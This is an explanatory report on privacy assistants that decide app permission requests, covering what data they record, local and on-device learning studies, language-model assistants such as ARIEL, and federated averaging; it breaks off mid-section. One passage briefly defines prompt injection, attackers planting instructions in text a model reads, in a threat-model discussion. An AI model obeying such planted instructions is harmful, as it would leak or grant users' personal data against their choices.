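# Building personal privacy assistants that expose little data: local processing, federated learning, differential privacy and secure computation

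## What is a privacy assistant, and what does it learn about its user?

A personal privacy assistant is software that learns a user's privacy preferences and then recommends or makes privacy decisions for that user. A privacy decision is a choice about one's personal data, such as whether an app may read the phone's location, who may see a photo, or whether a website may set tracking cookies. Researchers have worked on such assistants for more than a decade, mainly because people face more of these choices than they can attend to. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Smullen, Feng and colleagues, 2020) estimates that an average Android user faces over a hundred decisions for app permissions alone. Most people never configure many of these settings, and many express surprise and discomfort when they see what their settings allow.

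To predict a person's choices, an assistant needs information about that person, such as earlier decisions, answers to questions, and the time and place of each request. This information is itself personal data. Someone who installs the assistant to keep location data from app makers may end up giving the assistant's maker a fuller record than any single app would have had.

Engineers have several ways to build an assistant that exposes less data. Local processing keeps the model and the data on hardware the user controls. In federated learning, many phones train one shared model and send model updates (changes to the numbers inside the model) instead of raw data. A protocol called secure aggregation can limit the server to seeing only the sum of those updates. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what the system releases. Multi-party computation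 and homomorphic encryption let servers compute on data they cannot read. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor meant to hide data even from the machine's operator. These methods cover different stages of the assistant's work, and none protects against everyone. To choose among them, engineers first need to know what the assistant records and who could obtain it.

### Permission requests and other privacy decisions

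A privacy assistant on an Android phone might answer permission requests from apps. A permission lets an app use one category of data or one sensor, such as location, contacts or the camera, and Android shows a prompt when an app first requests it. If a taxi app requests location, the assistant compares the app, the permission and perhaps the time and place with what it has learned about the user, then chooses "allow" or "deny".

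The next step depends on the level of automation, which *Automating privacy decisions* (Morel and Fischer-Hübner, 2023) classifies as manual, semi-automated or fully automated. A semi-automated assistant proposes an answer and waits for the user to act on it. A fully automated one applies the answer without asking. This saves the most effort but makes errors harder to catch, since the taxi app may have the location before the user notices.

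Permissions are convenient to automate because they are binding. Once the user has denied access to location, the operating system withholds it. *AI-Driven Personalized Privacy Assistants* (Morel, Iwaya and Fischer-Hübner, 2025), a systematic review of 41 papers, distinguishes permissions from privacy preferences, which in its narrow technical sense only express what a user would like. For example, the browser signal Do Not Track carried the user's wish to websites, which were free to ignore it. Decisions about data sharing, such as limiting a social media post to friends, fall between the two because users cannot inspect the platform to check that it respects the limit. The review lists several papers that write "preferences" where they mean permissions. An assistant learns preferences in the everyday sense of what a person wants.

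Consent is different again because it is a legal act. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), it must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and expressed through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Tapping "allow" often grants both permission and consent, but not always. For example, a banking app that forwards account details to carry out a transfer can rely on its contract with the customer instead of consent. An assistant that answers the prompt without the user's involvement may therefore change a setting without producing valid consent. Morel and colleagues had planned to compare how assistants handle consent but found no paper that dealt with it.

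### What the assistant records

The same review sorts the data these assistants use into six kinds, and most assistants combine several. The right-hand column shows what each kind looks like for the phone assistant.

| Kind of data | What it covers | On the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Past decisions and current settings | Last week the user denied a game access to contacts |
| Attitudinal | Answers to questions about privacy | The user answered "no" to location for advertising |
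| Context | Place, time, activity, people nearby | The request came on a Sunday morning, near a church |
| Metadata | App name, purpose, frequency of access | A torch app read the location 200 times this week |
| Data type | The category of data at stake | Location, contacts, photos |
| Content | The data itself, or what one can infer from it | The photo shows a child |

A privacy assistant can learn from attitudinal data, such as questionnaire answers, or from behavioural data, such as a log of the user's past choices. People's answers often differ from what they do, and answering takes effort. One assistant in the review asks each user 50 questions. A log records what people actually did, but it includes every careless tap, and an assistant that learns from past choices can reinforce them even if the user no longer agrees with them.

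The kinds of data also differ in how much they reveal about the user. A torch app's request for location mostly reveals something about the app, but an assistant that logs where the user was at each request gradually builds up a location history. Content can be even more revealing, because an assistant has to process a photo to judge whether it is private.

### Training, inference and the cold start

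An assistant that uses machine learning works in two stages. In training, an algorithm adjusts a model until its output matches a set of known decisions. These usually come from many people, and developers have usually gathered them in one place. In inference, the finished model receives a new request and returns a prediction. This stage concerns one person, but it needs fresh details for every request.

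A design can protect data at one stage but not the other. For instance, Morel and colleagues classify an assistant as local if it makes decisions on the user's device. Their classification doesn't cover preparatory steps such as building profiles, so a "local" assistant may still depend on a model trained on a central collection of other people's choices.

A privacy assistant has no past decisions to learn from when a user is new, so it cannot yet personalise its predictions. Researchers call this the cold-start problem. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a permission assistant for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model carries out tasks such as booking a flight by calling other software. The assistant's model predicted 66.9% of decisions correctly with no history of the user's permissions, and a history from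 only one to four earlier tasks improved its accuracy by 10.8%.

The usual remedy is a privacy profile, a typical pattern of privacy choices that researchers find by grouping similar users. A new user answers a few questions, and the assistant assigns the closest profile as a starting point. *To Deny, or Not to Deny*, a draft from January 2016, describes how Liu, Andersen and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built the best-known example.

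The researchers recruited 84 Android users and gave them a permission manager that showed how often each app had used a permission and for what likely purpose, such as the app's own functions or targeted advertising. In the second week, participants also received a daily nudge, a message telling them, for example, which apps had been reading their location and how often. The researchers wanted settings that people had thought about, but Android at that time granted permissions by default, so a user who left a setting unchanged might have agreed with it or not known about it. For the same reason, they kept a setting only if the participant had opened the app during the study or had explicitly allowed or denied the request. This left 3,559 settings for 729 apps. Participants allowed 81% of these settings overall, but denied access to the call log 41% of the time and to the camera only 5% of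 the time.

To turn the settings into profiles, Liu and colleagues computed each person's average choice for every combination of app category, permission and purpose, on a scale from −1 (always deny) to 1 (always allow). Nobody has apps of every category, so they filled the gaps with statistical estimates. They then applied hierarchical clustering, which starts from individuals and repeatedly merges the most similar ones into larger groups, and settled on seven profiles. One generally permissive profile held 67 of the 84 participants, and another held the two people who denied most requests. The remaining 15 fell into five profiles whose choices varied with the kind of app and the purpose.

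For a new user, a decision tree picks at most five yes-or-no questions about apps on the user's phone, and the answers determine the user's profile. A classifier then predicts whether the user would allow or deny a permission, based on the profile, the app's category, the permission and its purpose. The assistant therefore needs the list of installed apps before it has observed any of the user's decisions.

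Liu and colleagues report accuracy as an F1 score. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's positive predictions that are right, with recall, the share of true positives that the model finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 reaches 100% only if precision and recall both do, and a low value of either pulls it down. The classifier scored 90.02% with profiles and 74.24% without them. The difference between these scores is more informative than the scores themselves. Since participants allowed 81% of requests, always answering "allow" would give an F1 of about 89.6% if "allow" is the positive answer, and zero if "deny" is. The score without profiles is so far below 89.6% that the researchers probably treated "deny" as the positive answer or averaged over both answers, but they do not say. They also used the same 84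 people to tune and score the method, with cross-validation (repeatedly training on four fifths of the data and testing on the rest), so the reported performance may be somewhat too high.

To check whether a group of 84 was enough to learn from, Liu and colleagues ran their method on an older survey in which 725 people had stated their preferences. With five or more profiles, data from 80 people already gave an F1 above 70%, and data from 400 improved it only marginally. If that holds more widely, a useful set of profiles may not require everyone's data. This would support data minimisation, the principle of collecting, sending and keeping only the personal data that the purpose needs.

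*Follow My Recommendations* (Liu, Andersen and colleagues, June 2016) reports a field study with 72 participants on their own phones. Of these, 49 used the assistant and 23 did not, according to *It's Automatic* (Spice, 2016), the university's announcement of the results. Users adopted 78.7% of the assistant's recommendations. Daily nudges then invited them to reconsider, and they changed only 5.1% of the settings they had adopted.

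An acceptance rate is an imperfect measure of correctness, because people may accept advice without examining it. In the January draft, which covered 51 participants, seven people accepted every recommendation, and five of them gave trust in the assistant as a reason. The low rate of reversals under repeated nudging is better evidence that the settings suited users. In the draft, the assistant did little for permissive users because it recommended only denials, and 13 of its 29 users received no recommendation. The sample may also be unrepresentative. The study software needed rooted phones, on which the owner has unlocked full control of the system. The profiles in the draft came from 84 people, of whom 78 were men, and the median age was 23. Liu and colleagues doubt that the profiles carry over to other populations, though the method might.

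Smullen and colleagues tried profiles on a larger and broader group, 994 Android users in the United States, who stated what they would allow for a sample of 108 apps. Their profiles make a recommendation only where enough members agree, with thresholds between 70% and 90%. Otherwise the phone asks the user. They also found that models which take the purpose of a request into account predict people's choices more accurately while asking them less. This improvement is attractive for privacy because the purpose is a property of the app, so a developer can add it to the model without recording anything more about where users are or what they do.

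A profile label can also expose less than the choices behind it. Knowing that someone belongs to the group of 67 permissive participants reveals little about them, but membership in the group of two reveals more. A system that stores or transmits profile labels should therefore avoid profiles that small.

### Assistants that read text

Since about 2023, researchers have also built assistants on large language models, which produce text in reply to text. These assistants need no training on the user's decisions. They put information about the user into the prompt, the text sent to the model along with the request, and the model uses that information to respond.

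Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, built a privacy assistant for smartphone permissions that is similar to the taxi example. During setup, the user writes a short privacy statement in ordinary language. The statement can contain a general attitude, a rule of thumb, or a concrete rule such as sharing location only for navigation. When an app requests a permission, the system gives the model this statement along with the app's identity, the permission and any available context, which may include screenshots, recent actions, the time and the phone's location. The model returns a decision with a reason. The researchers collected 307 privacy statements and 14,682 permission decisions to test this approach.

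Wu and colleagues give the model past decisions, written out as examples for it to continue, instead of a statement. They combine this with collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's choice from the choices of similar people. Their assistant therefore still uses other users' records, here those of 205 study participants.

These designs expose the user's data during inference instead of training. Nothing about the user enters the model's weights, but every request sends the statement or the decision history, along with the current context, to wherever the model runs. A screenshot, for example, may include a half-written message. If the model runs on a company's server, the company receives all of this. Morel and colleagues reviewed only one language-model assistant, a system for smart buildings called PrivacyOracle, which relied on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They observe that its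 users have to place all their trust in the provider, with little or no accountability in return.

### Why the record is sensitive

Location is the clearest case. Morel and colleagues point out that a visit to a clinic can reveal something about a person's health, and a visit to a church something about their religion. How much location data reveals depends on the place and time. A phone beside a church on a Sunday morning reveals much more about its owner than a phone at an office on a Wednesday. An assistant that takes this context into account has to process the same details that make the data revealing.

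Even a list of installed apps can single out a user. In *On the Unicity of Smartphone Applications*, Achara, Acs and Castelluccia (2015) studied 54,893 Android users of a research app that logged which apps were running whenever the battery level changed. Over seven months in 2013, these logs gave a nearly complete list of each person's apps, with an average of 42 after the researchers removed the system apps that everyone has. For 99% of users, nobody else in the dataset had the same list.

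An attacker rarely knows a whole list, so the researchers also asked how far a few apps would go. They defined unicity, for combinations of $K$ apps, as

$$H_1 = \frac{\text{combinations of } K \text{ apps that exactly one user has}}{\text{combinations of } K \text{ apps that at least one user has}}$$

Unicity was 0.75 with two apps and about 0.95 with four. One example of an attacker is an advertising company whose code sits inside several apps, so it knows that a certain phone has those apps. If it obtains a dataset of app lists without names, it can find the matching record and learn which other apps are on the phone.

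Sekara, Alessandretti and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal and cultural limits of privacy in smartphone app usage*, repeated the exercise with 3.5 million people in 33 countries and counted only apps that people had actually used. Over twelve months, 99.7% of them used a unique set of apps. An attacker who knew the four least popular apps on each person's phone could single out 91.2% of people, compared with 21.8% if the four apps were drawn at random from the phone.

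The 21.8% figure is lower than the earlier 95% partly because a larger dataset contains more people with the same apps, and partly because the apps were sampled differently. Achara and colleagues gave every combination in the dataset the same weight, however rare, whereas drawing apps from one person's phone tends to pick popular ones that many others also have. They had warned that the second method gives lower figures. For someone who happens to know four of a stranger's apps, 21.8% is probably the more realistic figure. The provider of a permission assistant can identify a user much more easily, because it may hold the full list of apps, which is unique for almost everyone.

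To identify someone whose set of apps is unique in a dataset, an attacker still needs a second source that links some of those apps to the person. But the apps themselves can also reveal personal information. Achara and colleagues cite earlier work that used the apps on a phone to predict a person's religion, relationship status and whether they had small children, and Sekara and colleagues add age, ethnicity and income. Google Play treats the list of installed apps as "personal and sensitive user data", according to the Android Developers documentation.

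A table of permission settings has a row for every app, so anyone who has the table also has the user's app list. Developers can reduce this exposure by storing app categories instead of app names. Liu and colleagues did this in their model, though their reason was to keep it from fitting too closely to individual apps. Categories make it harder to single a person out, but they protect less against guesses about personal traits, because the earlier work that Achara and colleagues cite could also predict traits from categories.

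Unlike an app list, the user's decisions show what they want to keep private and from whom. Neither study of app lists measured how much this reveals. Morel and Fischer-Hübner nonetheless conclude that profiling people's privacy preferences can itself be privacy-sensitive and calls for local processing or added protection.

### Who could get at the record

Five adversaries matter for the phone assistant.

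- A curious provider runs the assistant's server as promised but tries to learn what it can from the data that arrives. The technical term is an honest-but-curious server.
- A malicious or hacked server departs from the agreed protocol in order to extract data, for example by sending phones an altered model.
- Other participants in shared training receive the shared model and can probe it for traces of other people's decisions.
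- The requesting app is the party that the assistant exists to restrain. Its developer may try to influence the answer or to collect by another route what the user has refused.
- Someone with access to the device, such as a thief, a family member or an intruder using malware, can read what the assistant stores there.

A design that stops one adversary can leave another unaffected or even help it. For example, moving all the data onto the phone removes the provider's access, but protecting the data then depends more on the phone's security, which becomes the user's responsibility.

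The requesting app can also get the same information on its own. According to Android Developers, since Android 11 the system by default shows an app only a filtered list of the other apps on the phone, and an app on Google Play needs approval to see them all. But Gagel, Heider and Heid (2026), in *Permission Granted?*, found another way to query the list that remains unrestricted. They examined the 2,000 most popular apps on Google Play and found that some already use it. Protections inside the assistant cannot close this kind of gap in the operating system.

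Both language-model projects state a threat model, which sets out whom they defend against and whom they trust. Groschupp and colleagues trust the system that reports requests to the model. They assume that apps request more data than they need, but exclude apps that try to trick the model, for instance through prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read. Wu and colleagues assume that outside tools may be dishonest, malicious or compromised, and may try to steal data from the agent's memory. They trust the agent and the permission assistant inside it. Neither project treats the company that operates the assistant or its model as an adversary.

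That omission is typical of the field. Morel and colleagues found that hardly any of the 41 papers they reviewed consider how to protect users from the assistant itself. Only one, by Brandão and colleagues, used federated learning. Few described a threat model, and for some assistants the reviewers had to work out from the architecture whom a user must trust. The review covers research published up to early 2025, so it does not show what companies do in products they have not described.

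The evidence that the assistants help people is also weak. The reviewers used a standard checklist to grade how well 15 user studies support claims about cause and effect, and nine scored low or very low. Only two scored high, the field study by Liu and colleagues and one by Baarslag and colleagues on an assistant that negotiates permissions. The accuracy figures in the other papers are hard to compare because some researchers measured correct predictions of a decision, others the detection of data leaks, and others whether people found the outcome acceptable.

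## Can the assistant learn and decide on the user's own device?

An assistant can learn and decide about permission requests on the user's own device. In one field study, a model that ran and retrained entirely on people's phones matched their preferences about 95% of the time. However, the researchers had first trained it on decisions they had collected from other people.

An assistant's training and inference can happen in different places. Central training lets the provider learn from everyone's decisions and correct one model for all users. Central inference sends the server the details of every new request. In a study described below, phones logged about one sensitive permission request every six seconds, so a server that answered them all would get an almost continuous record of which apps were active. Local inference keeps that record off the server and works without a connection.

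| Design | What leaves the phone | Whom the user must trust | New users | Phone's workload and updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central training and inference | Past decisions and the details of every request | The provider | Benefit from other users' data at once | Little computing; the provider updates one model |
| Central training, local inference | Past decisions | The provider, plus the software on the phone | Benefit from other users' data at once | The phone downloads each new model |
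| Shared starting model, then local training and inference | Nothing from this user | The software on the phone | Benefit from volunteers' data, then from their own | The phone retrains, for instance while charging |
| Local training from scratch | Nothing | The software on the phone | Must answer many prompts first | The phone trains alone and gains nothing from others |

Whether anyone can explain a decision depends more on the type of model than on where it runs. Morel and colleagues counted only eight assistants with a fully transparent classification model, such as a decision tree, and only one paper that explicitly addressed explaining decisions to users. Local processing does let the phone show the user which earlier choices led to a new decision without sending that history to anyone.

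### A classifier small enough for a phone

The best evidence on local learning comes from a series of studies at Berkeley and partner institutions. In the main study, *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues gave members of a university research panel a modified version of Android and analysed data from the 131 people who used it for at least 20 days in early 2016. The software logged requests for ten sensitive permissions. About once a day, it picked a request that had just occurred, favouring frequent kinds, and asked whether the participant would have allowed it. Participants gave 4,224 answers, 60% of which were refusals. Refusing had no effect on the apps, so participants did not lose any features by doing so.

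The researchers then trained a support vector machine, a classifier that tries to separate the requests people allow from those they deny. Its inputs were the permission, the time of day, whether the requesting app was visible, and how often the user had refused similar requests before. For each participant, they trained it on the other 130 people's answers plus up to 12 of the participant's own. With all 12, the median accuracy was 96.8%. Participants gave about 32 answers on average, so at most about 20 remained for the test, and one person's score could easily be off by several points.

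For comparison, Android asks the first time an app requests a permission and reuses that answer from then on. This rule had a median accuracy of 84.6%, also after about 12 prompts. It is a simple form of local learning, since the phone stores one answer per app and permission and needs no server or data from other users. The improvement of 12 percentage points over this rule is therefore a rough estimate of what other people's data and a better model add together, but the comparison does not show how much each contributes.

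The same classifier depends heavily on the user's own answers. Its median accuracy was only 66.6% for people who had answered no prompts, while a version that relied on phone habits, such as browsing, calls and screen locking, reached 75%. These medians cover two kinds of user. About half the participants (53%) allowed or refused nearly everything, and the model could predict their decisions almost at once. The rest varied their answers with the circumstances, and without prompts the model was right about 56% of the time for them, little better than chance. Even after 12 prompts, the model was unsure about some decisions for ten of the 131 participants, and its median accuracy for those ten was 60%.

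Wijesekera and colleagues proposed a design in which a server trains the model and the phone uses it to make decisions. Every few prompts, the phone sends a description of the new answers, and the server returns an updated model as a list of weights. The model takes less than 10 kilobytes, and the daily traffic is at most 6 kilobytes. The researchers describe the server as trusted, but to limit the damage if someone breaks into it, the phone sends no names and expresses its measurements as distances from an average. This protection is weak because anyone who knows the average and the spread can recover the original values, and the server still receives information about which permissions the user refuses.

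They also tested a simpler classifier that a phone could train by itself. It uses stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights slightly after each new answer, so the phone does not have to reprocess the whole dataset. The researchers simulated answers arriving in chronological order and tested the model on the last fifth of the data, where its accuracy was 93.8%. They attribute the loss of accuracy to the refusal rates among its inputs, which become reliable only after several answers. A phone could do this training at night while charging, so no server would need the user's data.

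The International Computer Science Institute's *A Platform for Contextual Mobile Privacy* (2017) reports a field test in which 37 people used phones with a fully local model as their main phones for a week. The model retrained itself from occasional prompts. Across 253 apps and more than 1,100 decisions, it matched participants' preferences 95% of the time, compared with 80% for Android's rule. The published paper, *Contextualizing Privacy Decisions for Better Prediction (and Protection)* (2018), expresses this result as a 75% cut in the error rate.

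The review by Morel and colleagues credits "offline learning" with almost 95% accuracy and cites this 2018 paper, not the one from 2017. In *Contextual Permission Models for Better Privacy Protection*, a summary of their studies, Wijesekera, Reardon and colleagues use "offline" to describe the earlier classifier, which learned from data they had already collected, rather than a phone without a connection. The evidence for local learning still holds under either reading, since the simulation gave 93.8% and the field study 95%.

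This time refusals had consequences, and participants refused only 24% of requests, compared with 60% in the earlier study. The people and the requests also differed, so the consequences may not explain the whole gap. Still, a starting model that learns from hypothetical answers may well be too strict, and retraining on each phone can correct it. To soften the effect of refusals, the modified system sometimes gave the app fake data, and participants reported no crashes or lost features as a result.

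### How much context does the assistant need?

If an assistant can predict well without knowing where its user is, it does not need to record the user's location, even on the phone. Mendes, Cunha and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing User Privacy in Mobile Devices Through Prediction of Privacy Preferences*, studied this with 93 volunteers. For at least a week, each carried a phone that asked about permission checks as they happened and recorded the circumstances. Apps made an average of 837 requests per person per day. Participants answered about 3% of them, for a total of 65,261 decisions.

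Once the model knew the category of the app and the permission, adding context features such as location improved its predictions only minimally. Participants allowed 85% of requests while travelling, 74% at work and 65% at home, but people also use different apps in different places and treat those apps differently. For example, participants allowed 93% of requests from weather apps and refused almost 80% of those from games. The best model that did not need to ask the user anything further reached an F1 score of 88% and let through 28% fewer unwanted requests than standard Android.

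When participants also said whether they had expected the request, F1 rose to 92% and the reduction in unwanted access rose to 60%. The researchers could not predict these answers accurately enough from the other data, so an assistant would have to ask the user, which defeats much of the purpose of having one.

The two research groups disagree about how much it matters whether the requesting app is visible. Wijesekera and colleagues found visibility to be one of the strongest cues. In the data of Mendes and colleagues, people allowed 68% of requests from visible apps and 62% of requests from background apps, a small difference. The volunteers in the Mendes study were mostly young adults with technical skills, and many took part under pandemic travel restrictions, so the finding about location in particular should be replicated.

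Both studies suggest that personal data beyond the user's own decisions adds little. When Wijesekera and colleagues added browsing, call and screen-locking habits to the basic facts about each request, median accuracy rose from 83.7% to 83.9%. Adding the user's past refusal rates instead raised it to 92.2%. A phone can store these rates as counters, such as "refused three times out of four", without recording when or where each refusal happened. The habits seem worth collecting only for a user who has not yet answered any prompts, and even then a few prompts would improve accuracy more.

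### Language models on the phone

Assistants that use a language model are harder to fit on a phone. A model with four billion weights takes up about 8 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight. Compressing each weight to 4 bits usually reduces the model's quality somewhat and shrinks it to about 2 gigabytes, which is still some 200,000 times the size of the Berkeley classifier. Apple and Google have built models with a few billion weights into recent phones, but most tests of privacy assistants have used far larger models on company servers.

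Battery use also depends on how often the model runs. Even at 837 requests a day, running a language model for each one would be wasteful. The phone could instead store the model's answer for each combination of app, permission and visibility, and run the model only for new combinations.

Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, tested a method that relies less on the language model. Their system, ARIEL, checks whether a user's earlier decision settles a new request. It describes each request by the data, the person the data is about, the sender, the recipient and the purpose or conditions. For example, if a user once let a bank have their full US Social Security number to open an account, ARIEL would check whether that decision also covers the same bank's request for part of the number for the same purpose.

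1. In advance, the language model sorts kinds of data into levels of sensitivity. It also ranks recipients by how far the user trusts them, and does something similar for senders and purposes. It works from the user's earlier decisions and fills gaps with general social norms. The full number ends up on a higher level than the partial one.
2. When the request arrives, ARIEL looks for earlier requests that differ from it in at most one respect. It finds the one for the full number, which differs only in the data.
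3. The language model assigns the two differing items, the full and the partial number, to their levels.
4. Fixed rules compare the levels. The user allowed the more sensitive item, so ARIEL allows the less sensitive one.

Let $R'$ be the earlier request, $l'$ the user's decision on it, and $R$ the new request. Write $R \preceq R'$ if $R$ is on the same level as $R'$ or a lower one in every respect, where a higher level means more sensitive data, a less trusted recipient or a weaker reason. The earlier decision carries over if

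$$(l' = \text{allow and } R \preceq R') \quad \text{or} \quad (l' = \text{deny and } R' \preceq R)$$

The rule works in one direction only. Permission to share the partial number does not cover the full one, so ARIEL would ask the user before sharing the full number. Under the same rule, a phone user who let a taxi app read their precise location would also have allowed it to read their approximate location. If several earlier decisions apply and conflict, ARIEL follows the majority, or asks the user if there is a tie. The user can also trace each answer back to a particular earlier decision. This is a better explanation than a language model's own account of its reasoning, which often does not reflect how the model reached its answer.

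Flemings and colleagues tested ARIEL on two existing surveys about data sharing, one on smart-home assistants (500 people) and one on student records (302 people). For each person, ARIEL received 60 earlier answers and had to predict ten more. They compared it with putting the same 60 answers into the prompt and letting the model decide each request or leave it undecided.

ARIEL's best result was a 40.6% cut in F1 error, with GPT-5 on the student records. F1 for requests that people had approved rose from 74.4% to 84.8%, so the error, or distance from a perfect score, fell from 25.6 points to 15.2. But these scores leave out undecided requests, and ARIEL decided only 1,603 of 3,020, while plain prompting decided 2,961. On the requests ARIEL decided, GPT-5 with plain prompting and no option to abstain scored 82.0%. ARIEL therefore removed about 16% of the error on those requests, and most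 of its gain came from recognising which requests to leave to the user.

Small models may need this kind of help. Under plain prompting, Gemma 3 4B, an open model with about four billion weights, could leave requests undecided but did so only once in 8,020 requests. With ARIEL, it left about a third of them to the user, and its F1 on the rest was 13 points higher for the smart-home survey (75.5%) and 17 points higher for the student records (80.4%). The equal-terms comparison covers only the three large models, so it is unclear how much of Gemma's gain comes from better decisions. Flemings and colleagues conclude that ARIEL suits phones. Their experiments support this on accuracy, but they did not measure speed or battery use.

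ARIEL also works fairly well with a short history. In a test with Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smart-home survey, cutting the earlier answers from 60 to 20 lowered its F1 by 3.4%, compared with 8.8% for plain prompting. With 20 answers, it could decide considerably fewer requests because fewer earlier ones were close enough to compare. It cannot decide any requests for a new user with no history, and the researchers did not test a remedy. Half of the 20 errors they examined came from wrongly ordered levels, often because an item such as "housemate" had come up only once or twice.

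Groschupp and colleagues give the language model more freedom in their assistant, which works from the user's privacy statement. Without the statement, six large models agreed with the majority of participants on 75% to 86% of the tasks. Agreement with individuals was lower, at 66.5% for GPT-4o and 67.4% for Mistral Medium 3. Adding each person's statement raised these averages only to 70.4% and 69.9%, but the effect varied widely, with one user gaining 55 points and another losing 33. Agreement typically fell because people's decisions contradicted what they had written.

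Following a user's stated preferences can also be less safe. Six of the tasks described requests with no clear benefit or no connection to what the user was doing. The researchers considered refusal the right answer, but participants refused only 55% of the time. When Mistral also received the participants' statements, it allowed more of these requests, and the share of cases where it allowed something the participant had refused doubled from 4.4% to 8.8%. Across all tasks, however, the statements reduced this kind of error for both models. The risk therefore seems to come mainly from very permissive statements and unjustified requests. A developer could guard against it with a fixed rule that sends unjustified requests to the user, whatever the statement allows.

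Agreement rates may also understate how useful the models are. In 611 cases where GPT-4o and the participant disagreed on whether to allow access, participants sided with the model 49% of the time after reading its reason. Some may have noticed their own mistake, while others may simply have found the text persuasive, and the study's data cannot separate the two. None of the six models is small enough to run on a phone, so the agreement rates are at best a target for local assistants.

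### Sharing the work with a larger remote model

As a compromise, a small local model could handle easy requests and forward hard ones to a large remote model, so that the provider would see only part of the record. With Gemma, ARIEL left 26% of the smart-home requests and 46% of the student-record requests undecided, so a phone that forwarded these would still expose a large share. The forwarded requests would also be the unusual ones, which may well reveal more about the user than routine ones.

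It is also unclear whether the larger model would do much better on the requests that ARIEL cannot settle. Flemings and colleagues tested large models on these requests, though they did not test forwarding itself. On those from the smart-home survey, GPT-5 with the user's full history in the prompt reached an F1 of 60.4% for approvals, compared with 85.7% on the requests that ARIEL could settle. The unsettled requests seem hard because the user's past decisions do not contain the answer, and a more capable model cannot supply it. Asking the user is more private than forwarding the request, and probably more accurate.

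The assistant needs a usable measure of its own confidence to decide when to ask the user. Groschupp and colleagues used the probability that the model assigns to the word "allow" or "deny". With a very strict threshold for allowing and a loose one for denying, personalised GPT-4o decided 64% of tasks and never allowed anything the participant had refused. However, 30% of its decisions denied access that the participant had allowed. GPT-4o's probabilities rose with agreement among participants, but GPT-4.1's did not, and outside developers cannot see GPT-5's. Developers can always read a local model's probabilities, but they still have to check that these reflect real uncertainty.

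A provider may be able to reduce exposure by running the large model in advance on every popular app and permission, then sending the answers to all phones as one table. This could work because much of what a large model contributes is knowledge about apps, for example that a torch app does not need contacts. For 2,000 apps and six permissions, the table would have 12,000 short entries. Each phone would receive the whole table, so the provider would not learn which apps the user has installed. The local model would only have to adapt the general answers to the user. This was not tested in the studies above, but the 75% to 86% agreement with majority opinion suggests that such a table would be a reasonable start. If a task needs a large model to process personal details, the remaining option is a cloud service designed to hide data from its operator.

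### The case against keeping everything local

Morel and colleagues point out that users who keep their data on the phone have to protect it against malware and other attacks, which a professional provider may do better. A thief who gets into an unlocked phone can read the assistant's history, and a user who loses the phone without a backup loses the history too. A backup on a server lets the provider read the history unless the phone encrypts it with a key that the provider does not hold.

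This objection is partly right, but the extra risk is smaller than it looks. Whoever controls an unlocked phone can already see the installed apps, the permission settings and usually the messages and photos. The assistant mostly adds the record of circumstances, and the studies of context suggest that it can do without most of that. An intruder also has to break into phones one by one, while a single break-in at a provider can expose every user.

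Even with local processing, users have to trust the assistant's maker, which could release an update that sends data out. Researchers had to modify Android to build these assistants, because an ordinary app cannot answer permission prompts on the user's behalf. In practice, the company that supplies the operating system would have to build the assistant or give it special access. Users already trust that company with everything on the phone, so a local assistant need not add another party to trust. But if the company supplies the assistant and also sells advertising or apps, users have to rely on it to restrain its own products.

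Weak devices are a problem mainly for language models. A 10-kilobyte classifier should run on almost any smartphone, but a model that needs 2 gigabytes of memory will not run on many cheaper and older phones. Their owners would have to use a remote model and expose more data than people with expensive phones. For permissions, the small classifier avoids this unfairness, and it was accurate enough in the field study that there is little reason to prefer a language model. Language models make more sense for requests that do not fit a fixed list of permissions, such as those an AI agent receives while booking a flight.

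A purely local assistant cannot learn from other users, which is the most serious objection to it. A new user would face many prompts, and everyone would have to teach their phone separately that games rarely need contacts. The usual reply is to ship every phone with a pretrained model or a set of public privacy profiles. This can be done with little data. The 96.8% result needed only 130 other people, and Liu and colleagues gained little by going from 80 people to 400. A provider could pay a few hundred volunteers to record their decisions for some weeks and collect no data from anyone else. The phone can then choose the closest profile and adapt it without reporting which one it chose.

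The volunteers still give up their privacy, and others may be able to extract traces of their decisions from the shipped model. The volunteers' habits may also differ from those of later users, particularly in other countries or age groups, and the model will become outdated as new apps and permissions appear. The provider can recruit new volunteers from time to time, but it will not know where the model fails for ordinary users unless they report it. To learn from those users without collecting their decisions, the provider would have to train the model on their phones.

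## How can users train a shared model without uploading their decisions?

Users can train a shared model through federated learning, in which each phone trains a copy of the model on its user's decisions and sends a server the updated copy instead of the decisions. In the main published test on permission requests, a model trained this way matched users' decisions 88% of the time. However, the test included no one new to the system, and the server could read each phone's model.

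### One round of federated averaging

At Google, McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced the standard method, federated averaging, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They intended it for tasks where ordinary use of the phone supplies the correct answers. Permission requests are such a task, because each tap on "allow" or "deny" is the answer the model should have predicted. An assistant that answers automatically no longer collects these taps, so it would still have to ask the user from time to time.

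Each round has four steps.

1. The server picks a random group of phones and sends them the current model, which is a list of numbers called weights.
2. Each phone trains the model on its own user's decisions.
3. Each phone returns its new weights. The decisions stay on the phone.
4. The server averages the returned weights, counting phones with more decisions more heavily, and uses the result in the next round.

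In step 2, phone $k$ adjusts its weights $w^k$ one or more times:

$$w^k \leftarrow w^k - \eta \nabla F_k(w^k)$$

Here $F_k$ is the model's average error on that phone's decisions. The gradient $\nabla F_k$ is the direction in which the error grows fastest, so the phone moves the weights the opposite way. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the move. In step 4, the server computes

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

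where $S_t$ is the group of phones in round $t$, $n_k$ is the number of decisions on phone $k$, and $n$ is the total for the group.

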